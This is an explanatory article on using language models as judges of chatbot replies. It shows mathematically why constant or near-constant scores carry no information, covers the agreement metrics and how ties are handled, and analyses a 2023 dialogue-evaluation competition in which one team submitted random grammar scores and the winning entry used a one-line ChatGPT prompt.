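# Language models as judges of dialogue quality, and the problem of constant scores

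## How a language model rates a reply, and why a constant score carries no information

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. Companies build chatbots on these models, and a team that changes its chatbot has to find out whether the replies got better or worse. Human raters can tell, but they are slow and expensive, so many teams now use a second language model instead. They give it a conversation and a reply, and ask it to rate the reply with a number. This second model is called a *judge*, and the number is its *score*.

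A judge can rate one reply given the conversation before it (turn-level rating) or a whole conversation (dialogue-level rating). Teams usually want a separate score for each quality, or *dimension*, they care about, such as grammatical correctness, relevance or appropriateness. The prompt can include a few example replies with their ratings (*few-shot*) or none (*zero-shot*).

Sometimes a judge gives every reply, or nearly every reply, the same score. The score may be correct, but a constant score can't be used to rank replies. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) includes GPT-4's ratings of three chatbots' replies to the same conversation. The reply from Mitsuku, an older chatbot, missed the point, while the two from recent models fit well. GPT-4 rated the replies 2, 5 and 5 for relevance, and 5, 5 and 5 for fluency. The fluency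 scores are fair, since all three replies are fluent English, but they give no basis for choosing a chatbot.

### The parts of a rating prompt

Suppose a user tells a chatbot "I just got back from a week in Lisbon", and the chatbot answers "That sound lovely, did you tried the custard tarts?" A zero-shot prompt for grammatical correctness could run like this:

> A user told a chatbot, "I just got back from a week in Lisbon." The chatbot replied, "That sound lovely, did you tried the custard tarts?" Rate the grammatical correctness of the reply with a whole number from 1 (errors throughout) to 5 (no errors). Ignore whether the reply is interesting or relevant. Print only the number.

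The prompt contains the context, the reply, the dimension with a short definition, the scale with what each end means, and an instruction about the output. A good judge should print something like 2 or 3 here. A program then searches the output for a number between 1 and 5 and stores it.

That last step can fail, because a model may print a sentence, a fraction, or a continuation of the chat instead of a plain number. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, asked for scores on five dimensions in one prompt, extracted them with simple matching rules, and fixed the rare failures by hand. Weaker models fail more often, and the program needs a rule for those cases. Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues (2023), in *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat*, filled in a 3 whenever the output did not follow the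 format, which can produce constant scores that reflect no judgement.

Chance also affects the score, because a language model normally draws each word at random from the probabilities it has computed. The same prompt can therefore yield a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate each response ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs to reduce this variation. The probabilities contain more detail than the printed number, but the extraction step discards them.

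The scale specified in the prompt can strongly affect the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, varied the scale's width, step size and starting point in zero-shot prompts, and found some of the largest changes in scores with narrow scales and unusual starting points. A wide scale does not guarantee fine distinctions, though. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, scored 15,406 candidate responses with three judges and found that a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. That is two or three times what a 1–5 scale gave, although the wider scale has about twenty times as many levels. Scores also don't always cluster at the top. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters put 25.4% of their ratings across six traits, including grammar, at levels 4 and 5, while five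 of the judges put at most 9.3% of their scores for any one trait there.

### Why word overlap failed

Before researchers prompted language models to judge dialogue, they borrowed automatic metrics from machine translation and summarization. BLEU, the best known, counts how many short word sequences in the reply also occur in a reference reply that a person wrote. It works fairly well for translation, because two good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but less well for dialogue, where two good replies often share none.

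*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests going to the cinema. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both are reasonable, but BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference, gives the model's reply 0. On 100 replies from Twitter, the best overlap metric (BLEU on word pairs) reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. ROUGE, the usual summarization metric, reached 0.12. On technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Disagreement among the raters does not explain these results, because when they were split into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

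Unlike word-overlap metrics, a prompted judge needs no reference reply. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 language models on 12 datasets. At turn level, the best open model, Tulu-13B, reached an average Pearson correlation of 0.44 over five dimensions, and ChatGPT scored about 0.11 higher. These figures may be slightly too high, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings for dimensions that people had never annotated, but they are still well above those for word overlap.

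### Measuring agreement with people

To check a judge, researchers collect human ratings for a set of replies and compare. Write $h_i$ for the human rating of reply $i$, $j_i$ for the judge's score, and $n$ for the number of replies. *Exact agreement* is the share of replies for which $j_i = h_i$. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the two numbers, and *signed bias* keeps the direction of the difference:

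$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |j_i - h_i|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (j_i - h_i).$$

*Cohen's kappa* corrects exact agreement for luck. With $p_o$ for exact agreement, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_h(k)\,p_j(k),$$

where $p_h(k)$ and $p_j(k)$ are the shares of replies to which people and the judge give the number $k$. The term $p_e$ is the agreement the two would reach if each kept their usual proportions of 5s, 4s and so on but dealt them out blindly. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than this luck.

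*Pearson's correlation* asks whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(j_i - \bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (j_i - \bar j)^2}},$$

with $\bar h$ and $\bar j$ for the averages. *Spearman's correlation* applies the same formula to ranks in place of the numbers, and items with equal numbers share the average of their ranks.

Correlation ignores the level of the scores. A judge that always scores one point below the human rating has perfect correlation but zero exact agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, therefore recommends reading the two measures separately, using correlation to check whether the judge keeps the experts' ordering and agreement to check whether it assigns their labels. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges correlated with human ratings at 0.80 or better, but only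 27 of those 36 passed a kappa-based test comparing them with human annotators.

Now suppose the judge prints the same number $c$ every time. Its average is also $c$, so every term $j_i - \bar j$ is zero. The numerator and denominator of Pearson's formula are then both zero, so the correlation is undefined. Spearman's correlation is also undefined, because all the judge's ranks are equal. Kappa is still defined. Since $p_j(c) = 1$, the agreement expected by luck, $p_e$, is the share of replies that people rated $c$. This is also the actual agreement $p_o$, so the numerator is zero and kappa is 0, no matter how high the exact agreement.

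Information theory gives the general version of this. The *mutual information* between human ratings and scores,

$$I(H;J) = \sum_{h,j} p(h,j)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h,j)}{p(h)\,p(j)},$$

measures in bits how much the score reduces one's uncertainty about the human rating. For a constant score, $p(j) = 1$ and $p(h,j) = p(h)$, so every logarithm is $\log_2 1 = 0$ and the sum is zero. It also follows that no later processing of the score alone can help. Any function of a constant is another constant.

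Teams often check whether a judge repeats its own verdicts, but a judge that gives every reply the same score passes this check perfectly. To guard against this, *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords prompts and looks for changed verdicts, also reports the entropy of each judge's decisions, which is 0 bits for a judge that always gives the same answer. The lowest entropy among its 25 judges was 0.881 bits, against 1 bit for an even split between two answers, so none had collapsed to a single answer. Even when a judge's scores vary between replies, repeatability is weak evidence that they are accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, yet its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.275 with the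 average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average.

### Ten replies and one 4

Suppose people rate the grammar of ten replies 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 5, 2, 5, 5, 4, and the judge gives all ten a 5. It matches people on seven replies, so exact agreement is 70%. It misses by 1, 3 and 1 on the others, so the mean absolute error is 0.5 on a five-point scale. Someone who saw only those two figures might well deploy this judge. Yet kappa is $(0.7 - 0.7)/(1 - 0.7) = 0$, and both correlations are undefined. Seeing the judge's score does not reduce the uncertainty in the human ratings, which is 1.16 bits per reply.

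Let the judge print a single 4 somewhere. What happens depends on where the 4 lands.

| Judge's scores | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error | Kappa | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for every reply | 70% | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| one 4, where people gave 2 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| one 4, where people gave 4 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| one 4, where people gave 5 | 60% | 0.6 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

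If the 4 falls on the reply that people rated 2, Pearson's correlation is 0.90, which would look like an excellent result. If it falls on one of the replies that people rated 5, the correlation is −0.18. Each of these judges differs from the constant one by a single score. The best placement also depends on the measure. Kappa is highest when the 4 matches a human 4 exactly, while Pearson's correlation is highest when the 4 falls on the worst reply.

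With one deviating score the formula reduces to something simple. Let $\sigma_h$ be the standard deviation of the human ratings (dividing by $n$). If the judge marks down only reply $i$, then

$$r = \frac{\bar h - h_i}{\sigma_h \sqrt{n-1}}.$$

The size of the deduction cancels out, so a 1 in place of the 4 would give the same correlation. For a given number of replies, the correlation depends only on how far below the human average the chosen reply lies. The reply with a 2 lies 2.71 standard deviations below, and dividing by $\sqrt{9} = 3$ gives 0.90. With a thousand replies, happening to choose one equally far below the average would give only 0.09. A correlation that depends on one item is therefore mostly a problem of small test sets. But small sets are common, since teams often compute correlations within one conversation or for a handful of systems and then average them.

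The choice of replies matters as much as the judge. Without the reply that people rated 2, the judge in the example that had a correlation of 0.90 is left with nine 5s, and no correlation can be computed. Psychometricians call the milder form of this *range restriction*. When test items differ less in quality, a reliability coefficient or correlation tends to be lower for the same accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that errs on 4.72% of its verdicts and moved a standard internal-consistency coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the responses differed.

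Human ratings can also be constant. Mendonça and colleagues had three expert annotators rate 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and all three rated every dialogue as good for fluency. Correlation with constant ratings is undefined, so the researchers reported accuracy instead, and the judges scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A program that always prints "good" without reading the dialogues would also score 1.00. A constant score for grammar may therefore be accurate, because the replies may no longer contain bad grammar. Telling an accurate judge from one that cannot detect bad grammar requires adding replies that contain it.

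### What the software does with a constant

Most statistical packages don't return a number for a correlation when one input is constant. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, issues a warning and returns "nan" (not a number) when either input to its Pearson function is constant, and it has a matching warning for Spearman. The correlation function in R, a statistics language, warns that "the standard deviation is zero", as Statistics Globe's *R Warning Message in cor()* demonstrates with a vector of five 1s. tidymodels (2025), a collection of R packages, explains the division by zero in its warning and returns "NA", R's marker for a missing value.

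Kappa is different, because a constant judge has a valid kappa of 0 as long as the human ratings vary. Kappa is undefined when the judge and the humans give every reply the same label. In that case, scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score* returns "nan" by default and, since version 1.9, lets the user substitute a value between −1 and 1.

None of this protects against the near-constant judge. SciPy has a second warning for "nearly" constant input, but it targets rounding errors and appears only when the deviations from the mean are about ten trillion times smaller than the mean. A single 4 among any number of 5s produces much larger deviations, so the function returns 0.90 or −0.18 without a warning.

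How an analyst handles an undefined correlation ("nan") can change a conclusion. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that machine translation researchers usually computed a correlation for each source sentence, over roughly 15 translations, and left undefined correlations out of the average. A metric can then raise its average by giving the same score to every translation of a sentence when they are hard to rank. When the researchers rounded a metric's finely graded scores into a few coarse buckets, its average correlation rose by a wide margin because the difficult sentences were no longer counted. Entering a 0 for each undefined correlation would remove this advantage, but it would also penalize a metric for tying translations that people had tied.

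### Constant scores and random scores

Entering 0 also treats the constant judge like one that uses a random number generator, which is how Plátek and colleagues scored grammatical correctness. The two are equally uninformative, but the constant judge gives every reply the same score, while the random judge's scores vary.

Random scores vary, so their correlation with human ratings nearly always exists. Its expected value is 0, but any single test will land somewhere around 0. SciPy's documentation gives the exact distribution for independent, normally distributed data, a beta distribution stretched over the range from −1 to 1 with both parameters equal to $n/2 - 1$. A beta distribution with equal parameters $a$, stretched in this way, has variance $1/(2a+1)$. Putting in $a = n/2 - 1$ gives $1/(n-1)$, hence a standard deviation of

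$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

The correlation between random numbers has a standard deviation of 0.33 for ten replies, 0.10 for a hundred, and 0.03 for a thousand. ROUGE's correlation of 0.12 on 100 Twitter replies is therefore only slightly more than one standard deviation above zero, the average for random numbers.

The standard deviation does not depend on the normal distribution. Suppose the judge gives nine of the ten replies a 5 and one, chosen at random, a 4. One time in ten, the 4 lands on the reply that people rated 2, and the correlation is 0.90. Two times in ten it lands on a reply they rated 4, for a correlation of 0.18, and seven times in ten on a reply they rated 5, for −0.18. These correlations average exactly 0, with a standard deviation of exactly one third, the same as for a judge that prints pure noise. However, their distribution is lopsided, with the correlation usually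 slightly negative and occasionally very high.

A constant score does much better than random scores on the absolute measures. Scores drawn evenly from 1 to 5 would match the ten human ratings 20% of the time on average, with a mean absolute error of 1.82, against 70% and 0.5 for the judge that always prints 5. A constant also does less harm in a composite. If a team averages four dimensions into one overall score, a constant grammar score shifts every reply by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas a random one scrambles it. Entropy wrongly favors the random scores, which have the maximum possible on a five-point scale, 2.32 bits, but carry no information about the replies. High entropy therefore shows only that a judge is not constant.

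### How ties count

Between the constant judge and a fully discriminating one lies a range of judges that tie many replies and separate some. *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation that works on pairs, makes this visible. Take every pair of replies. The pair is concordant if people and the judge put the two replies in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Let $C$ and $D$ be the numbers of such pairs, $T_h$ the pairs that only people tie, $T_j$ those that only the judge ties, and $T_{hj}$ those that both tie. Two common versions of tau, and the *pairwise accuracy* that Deutsch and colleagues propose in their place, are

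$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T_h + T_j + T_{hj}}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j)}},$$

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C + T_{hj}}{C + D + T_h + T_j + T_{hj}}.$$

SciPy computes $\tau_b$ unless told otherwise, and so does R when there are ties, according to R Documentation's *Correlation, Variance and Covariance (Matrices)*.

The ten replies form 45 pairs, and people tie 22 of them. For the judge that always prints 5, $\tau_a$ is 0, $\tau_b$ is undefined (0/0), and pairwise accuracy is 22/45, or 49%. If the judge instead gives the worst reply a 4, nine pairs become concordant, so $\tau_a$ is 0.20, $\tau_b$ is 0.63 and accuracy is 69%. The two coefficients differ only because they treat the 36 pairs that the judge still ties differently. $\tau_a$ counts all 36 in its denominator, while $\tau_b$ leaves out the 22 that people also tie and counts the other 14 in only one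 of the two factors under the square root.

Deutsch and colleagues argue for pairwise accuracy with an example of six translations, to which people give error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so assigns different scores to six pairs that people tied. $\tau_b$ hardly separates the two metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77, while accuracy gives 93% and 60%. Accuracy is also defined for every input, including constant scores, but a constant judge gets credit for every pair that people tied. In their English–German data people tied 53% of the pairs, so a metric that gave every translation the same score would be about 53% accurate. Pairwise accuracy should therefore be reported with that baseline, as exact agreement should be reported with kappa.

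The right treatment of ties depends on what the scores are for. A team that wants the best of several replies has to break ties at random if the judge gives no further information. Gondara and colleagues studied this case with judges that select training data. With yes/no verdicts, replies tied for the top score on 77 to 78% of prompts, so most selections were random. $\tau_b$ is the wrong measure for selection, because the yes/no format scored best on it of all the formats they compared, despite scoring worst on $\tau_a$ and on agreement on the top choice.

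Random tie-breaking can also make a judge look better than it is. Girrbach and colleagues give the example of a judge that ties half of all pairs, gets 40% right and gets 10% wrong. If coin flips settle the ties, its accuracy will be 65%. They broke ties at random in their own benchmark comparison, but in a separate analysis they kept the ties and measured agreement with GPT-4's preferences in two ways. Strict agreement counts a tie as a failure, and lenient agreement counts it as a success. Qwen2.5 70B, rating single responses from 1 to 5, agreed with GPT-4 on 35.7% of pairs by the strict measure and 87.5% by the lenient one, because it tied more than half of them. On a 1–10 scale the figures were 38.9% and 83.1%, so doubling the number of scores removed only a few of the ties.

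A model can give two replies the same score and still be able to tell which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge that scored each reply separately from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and tied 67% of pairs. The researchers then showed it both replies together and asked which was better. On 3,662 pairs that it had tied although the reference labels favoured one reply, GPT-5 picked a side 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. The model therefore had much of the missing information, but lost it when it reduced each reply to a single number.

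## A 2023 competition entry that submitted random grammar scores

The Dialogue System Technology Challenge is a recurring research competition. Its organizers publish tasks and data, then rank the teams' systems on a test set whose human ratings stay hidden until the end. In Track 4 of the eleventh round, in 2023, teams submitted automatic metrics meant to score chatbot conversations as people would. A group at Charles University in Prague, listed in the results as Team 6, submitted an entry with random numbers in place of grammar scores.

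### The task and the results

Team 6 entered Task 2, which tested robustness. Metrics scored reworded English replies, and the organizers compared those scores with human ratings of the original wording. A rewording keeps the meaning, so a robust metric should score both versions about the same. This reasoning is weakest for grammar, because rewording can add or remove errors.

*Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, by the organizers Rodríguez-Cantelar, Tang and colleagues (2023), defines four turn-level dimensions. An appropriate reply suits the dialogue so far, a relevant one is on topic with the last few turns, and a content-rich one is informative, with long sentences that mention several entities. A grammatically correct reply is free of "grammatical and semantic errors", which covers more than grammar. In one sample conversation,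 a chatbot that has said pets would slow it down later claims to have dogs and cats. Plátek and colleagues (Team 6) rated that reply 2 out of 5 for grammar. Its only formal fault is missing punctuation, but they gave other unpunctuated replies a 5, so they probably marked it down for the contradiction.

For each submission, the organizers computed Spearman's correlation with the human ratings on each of the four dimensions and averaged the results. They ranked each team by its best submission. Of the 2,105 turns in the test set, 1,701 came from 59 new conversations with three chatbots (679 turns with BlenderBot 3, 560 with GPT-3.5 and 462 with ChatGPT), and 404 came from older collections. Plátek and colleagues give much larger figures, 3,470 dialogues and 130,000 turns, but the organizers' overview gives those numbers for a Chinese development set.

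| Entry in Task 2, turn level | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Team 4 (winner) | 0.4890 |
| Team 6, ChatGPT with retrieved examples | 0.4190 |
| Team 7 | 0.3833 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.3387 |
| Team 3 | 0.2697 |
| Team 6, regression network | 0.1742 |
| Team 1 | 0.1537 |
| Team 6, fixed prompts and random grammar scores | 0.0807 |

The baseline averaged two numbers instead of asking a model for a rating. One was the similarity in meaning between the reply and the sentence before it, and the other was the probability a small language model assigned to the reply given that context. Two of Team 6's three systems scored well below the baseline.

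### Three systems in two weeks

Plátek and colleagues built all three systems in two weeks. No data with human ratings on the four dimensions was available, so they used hand-made formulas to convert other ratings from older datasets.

Their first system used fixed prompts with three open models, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-30B and TK-Instruct-11B. Each prompt covered one dimension and always contained the same two example replies with ratings. The team tried several wordings per model and kept the best combination of model and wording for each dimension. They chose OPT-30B for appropriateness and relevance, and TK-Instruct for content richness. For grammatical correctness, they submitted random numbers.

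The team assumed that a model's internal activations might encode the relevant features of a reply even when the model failed to print a score. Their second system therefore ignored the printed text and fed the activations, averaged and maximized over layers and words, to four small neural networks, one per dimension. These networks always produce a number, but the team had trained them on badly scaled ratings. In one dataset, for example, the ratings ran from 0 to 2.2, while the target scale ran from 1 to 5. The networks did well on the development data and poorly on the test set.

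The third system used ChatGPT to score replies. The team converted every rated conversation in their development data into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new reply, a program found the most similar conversations and added them to the prompt as examples, along with their ratings. The team prompted ChatGPT for a continuous score between 1 and 5. They placed second with this system.

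### Two accounts of the missing grammar scores

The organizers and the team explain the random numbers differently. According to Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues, Team 6 submitted them because the language model had predicted "uninformative constant scores". According to Plátek and colleagues, most of the grammar outputs were malformed, meaning they did not contain a score in the requested format.

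Plátek and colleagues report that when the model gave a malformed output, it had usually treated part of the conversation as its instruction and written the next turn of the chat instead of rating the last one. They entered a score of 3 whenever this happened.

The default score of 3 may reconcile the two accounts. If the model continues the chat for nearly every grammar prompt, the program finds no number and stores a 3 each time. Someone reading the score file would then see almost nothing but 3s and might well conclude that the model rates every reply the same, although it has rated hardly any. The organizers had asked participants to describe their own systems, so the phrase about constant scores probably also came from the team.

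This link is an inference that neither paper confirms. The model may also have given the same number whenever it did answer. Neither paper reports the constant's value, which would help distinguish the two explanations, since 3s would suggest the default and 5s a lenient model. The raw outputs would show which is correct.

A default does damage even when some of the outputs are usable. Let $q$ be the share of outputs with a valid score, and suppose that failures have nothing to do with a reply's quality. Let the valid scores have mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and Pearson correlation $r$ with the human ratings. Write $d$ for the default. The stored score is $d + Z(j-d)$, where $j$ is the score the model would give and $Z$ is 1 for a valid output and 0 for a malformed one. Its covariance with the human ratings is $q$ times that of $j$, and its variance is $q\sigma^2 + q(1-q)(\mu-d)^2$.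 The correlation of the stored scores is therefore

$$r_{\text{stored}} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{1 + (1-q)\,(\mu-d)^2/\sigma^2}}.$$

A judge might have $r = 0.4$ and valid grammar scores that average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. If only one output in ten is valid and the program fills in 3 for the rest, the correlation falls to 0.06. If the program fills in 4.5, the judge's own average, the correlation falls to 0.13. A neutral-looking 3 is a poor default when most replies deserve a 4 or 5, because it ranks every reply without a valid score near the bottom.

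In practice, failures probably depend on the replies. Plátek and colleagues often found that a promising prompt produced malformed outputs when they ran it on conversations from a different chatbot. The default score then marks replies from that chatbot. If people rate those replies low, the stored scores will correlate positively with the human ratings even though the judge has contributed nothing, and the correlation will be negative if people rate them high. A safer program records each failure as missing and reports the number of failures.

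### What the random numbers cost

Random scores have an expected correlation of 0. If the grammar correlation was exactly 0 and the average across all four dimensions was 0.0807, the other three correlations must add up to $4 \times 0.0807 = 0.323$, or 0.108 each on average.

The correlation for the random grammar scores was probably not exactly 0. About 1,700 test turns had grammar ratings, so the correlation of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.024. If the actual correlation was within two standard deviations of 0, the average correlation for the other three dimensions was between 0.09 and 0.12.

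The random numbers therefore explain little of the system's poor result. Even with the grammar correlation of 0.402 that the team's ChatGPT system achieved, the average would have risen to only 0.18, still far below the baseline. Plátek and colleagues also attribute the poor result to the small number of valid outputs on the other dimensions. It did not affect the team's rank, because the organizers counted only the team's best submission.

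ChatGPT could not have reached 0.402 on grammar if the human ratings had hardly varied or had followed no pattern. It was therefore possible to score grammar on this test set, and the constant scores came from the open models or from the program that read their outputs. The ChatGPT system also reached 0.488 on appropriateness, 0.452 on content richness and 0.361 on relevance. The four figures average 0.426, slightly more than the official 0.4190, and neither paper explains the difference.

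Grammar was still hard for other entries. *Parallel Corpora Alignment Framework for Multilingual and Robust Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), Team 7's paper, breaks down the English results of Task 1, the track's multilingual task. The organizers' baseline correlated at 0.194 with human grammar ratings and at 0.31 to 0.34 with ratings on the other three dimensions. Team 7's own metric reached 0.573 on content richness but only 0.025 on grammar, no better than chance. The metric may have failed on grammar because the team had trained it to represent translations of the same sentence similarly, which rewards a model for ignoring wording.

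### What changed with chat models and examples

After the deadline, Plátek and colleagues ran further tests on appropriateness with a newer version of ChatGPT and with Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model that Meta had just released. With an improved prompt, they obtained these correlations with the human ratings:

| Examples in the prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4536 | 0.3310 |
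| two fixed examples | 0.6136 | 0.3756 |
| two retrieved examples | 0.5962 | 0.3683 |

Two rated examples helped ChatGPT a great deal, but retrieving similar examples worked no better than using the same two every time, so the search that distinguished the team's best entry was probably unnecessary. Llama 2 gained less, and the gain depended on the prompt's wording. With a prompt closer to the original, its correlation fell from 0.3914 without examples to 0.3551 with two fixed ones.

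Small edits to the prompt also seemed to matter. ChatGPT with retrieved examples had a correlation of 0.4880 in the competition. This rose to 0.5462 after the team tidied up the template and its line breaks, and to 0.5962 after they reworded it. The team also switched to a newer version of ChatGPT in the first of these steps, so that gain can't be attributed to the template alone. Asking for all four dimensions in one prompt, with fixed examples, gave a modestly lower correlation, 0.5334, with a quarter of the calls.

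In every configuration of these later tests, fewer than 1% of outputs failed to yield a score. Llama 2 7B has about a quarter of the parameters of OPT-30B, so the earlier models did not fail because they were too small. Llama 2 and ChatGPT were trained to follow instructions in a conversation, and the team had already noticed in the competition that instruction-trained models kept to the format more reliably. The competition's open models date from 2022, so their failure rates should not be taken as typical of later models.

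### A high overall correlation with little discrimination inside it

The ChatGPT system's correlation on appropriateness was 0.488 overall but lower within each chatbot's replies. It was 0.383 on BlenderBot 3's replies, 0.122 on ChatGPT's and 0.091 on GPT-3's. For relevance, the correlation was 0.361 overall, but 0.060 on ChatGPT's replies and 0.007 on GPT-3's. The judge rightly scored ChatGPT's replies as good, but its scores barely distinguished the better ones from the worse. Plátek and colleagues conclude that such judges can compare chatbots but not individual replies.

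An invented example shows how large the gap between the two can get. Suppose half of the replies come from a chatbot that people rate 4.5 on average, and half from one they rate 3. Within each half, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.75. A judge recognizes which chatbot wrote each reply and gives the first chatbot's replies a 5 and the second's a 3. The variance between the two halves is $0.75^2$, the same as the variance within them, so the judge's scores explain half of the total variance in the ratings. Their overall Pearson correlation with the ratings is $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. But the scores are constant within each chatbot, so the judge is useless to a team that wants to improve one of them.

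Two other things complicate the comparison. ChatGPT's replies were mostly good, and the narrow range of their ratings lowers the correlation. The pooled figure also mixes scales, because human ratings ran from 0 to 1 in two of the older collections and from 1 to 5 elsewhere, and the organizers had not converted them. Every reply from those two collections therefore ranked at or near the bottom in the human ratings, so a judge's correlation rose or fell depending on how it scored those collections as a whole.

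### Why the team's own ratings misled it

Before the test, the organizers released a small set of unrated replies for rehearsal. The set had 156 turns according to Plátek and colleagues, and 157 according to the organizers' overview. Plátek and colleagues rated the replies themselves and used them to choose models, prompts and other settings. They assumed that the replies came from the same distribution as the test set.

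When the organizers published the test ratings, the team compared histograms for appropriateness and found that the human ratings were distributed clearly differently in the rehearsal and test sets. ChatGPT's scores also clustered at the ends of the scale on the rehearsal set but not on the test set. Most test turns came from conversations with BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT, which the team had not seen in the development or rehearsal data. The raters may also have scored differently, since the team rated one set and crowd workers rated most of the other.

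This mismatch matters because a prompt's correlation depends on the replies as well as on the prompt. A prompt that only separates good replies from bad will do well on a rehearsal set of mostly very good and very bad replies, but it can fail on a test set full of middling and good ones, which requires finer distinctions. Plátek and colleagues believe the mismatch hurt all their systems, though they did not rerun the selection on better data to measure the loss. They also regret selecting on appropriateness alone. A model and prompt chosen for one dimension may not suit the other three.

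Even if the replies had been well matched, 156 would have been a small sample. When two sets of scores are unrelated, their correlation over 156 items has a standard deviation of 0.08. Many of the prompts in the team's later tests differed by less than that, so the best prompt on the rehearsal set may have come first by chance.

### The winning entry

Team 4 won with a much plainer prompt. Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*, gave ChatGPT the context and the reply, named the dimension, and asked for an evaluation from 1 to 5. The prompt ended "Provide a single score and nothing else." It included no examples and didn't define the dimension.

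Team 4 set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to 0. Three runs on one dataset then differed by only 0.018 on average. Sometimes ChatGPT continued the conversation instead of scoring it, as Team 6's open models had done. Team 4's program then repeated the question until it got a score, so no default score entered the data. This works when failures are rare, but it could go on forever with a model that fails on most prompts.

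The winning system combined ChatGPT's four scores with four other measures, which came from smaller language models:

- one trained to tell intact sentences from sentences with shuffled, missing or repeated words
- one trained to tell the actual next reply from a randomly chosen one
- one that measured how predictable the words of the reply were
- one trained on Reddit posts to recognize engaging replies

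For each dimension, the final score was a weighted sum of all eight measures. Each measure's weight was proportional to the square of its correlation with human ratings in the development data, but measures without a statistically significant correlation normally got no weight.

Oddly, the weights for grammar were nearly equal for ChatGPT's grammar score (0.258), relevance score (0.242) and appropriateness score (0.238). The detector of scrambled sentences, the measure closest to grammar in the narrow sense, received only 0.021. Apparently ChatGPT gave much the same score whatever the dimension, or the human grammar ratings in the development data largely followed the general quality of the reply, or both. Mendonça and colleagues found that whenever ChatGPT and the human raters differed by more than 3 points, ChatGPT had given the lower score. In one such reply, a chatbot claims that "weed"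 manufactured tennis rackets. People gave it 4.3 or more on all four dimensions, and ChatGPT gave it a 1 or 2 on each. In another, people rated the grammar 5 and ChatGPT rated it 1. These overly harsh scores show that in early 2023 a prompted judge's grammar scores could vary widely for reasons that had little to do with grammar.

Four submissions from the team show how much each part contributed. The smaller models alone reached 0.3320, about the same as the baseline. ChatGPT's score for the relevant dimension, used directly, reached 0.4427. A weighted sum of ChatGPT's four scores reached 0.4756, and adding the smaller models raised this to 0.4890. The one-line prompt would therefore have won without any ensemble, by 0.024 over Team 6. The weighted sum may help partly by breaking ties, since it can take many more values than a single whole-number score. It also evens out errors in the individual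 scores, and the results don't distinguish the two effects.

The prompt worked less well for whole conversations, where the baseline came first with a correlation of 0.4800 and Team 4's full system reached 0.3031. But with 59 conversations, the correlation between unrelated scores has a standard deviation of 0.13, so this ranking is less certain than the one for turns.

Mendonça and colleagues also questioned whether grammar was still worth rating. In their view, new language models no longer produced incorrect or incoherent replies, so a score for linguistic competence had stopped being informative.

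### The next round, without grammar

When the challenge returned to evaluation in 2025, grammar was no longer one of the rated dimensions. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as rating whole conversations on ten dimensions: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. Participants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The development set had 185 rated conversations, and the test set had 120.

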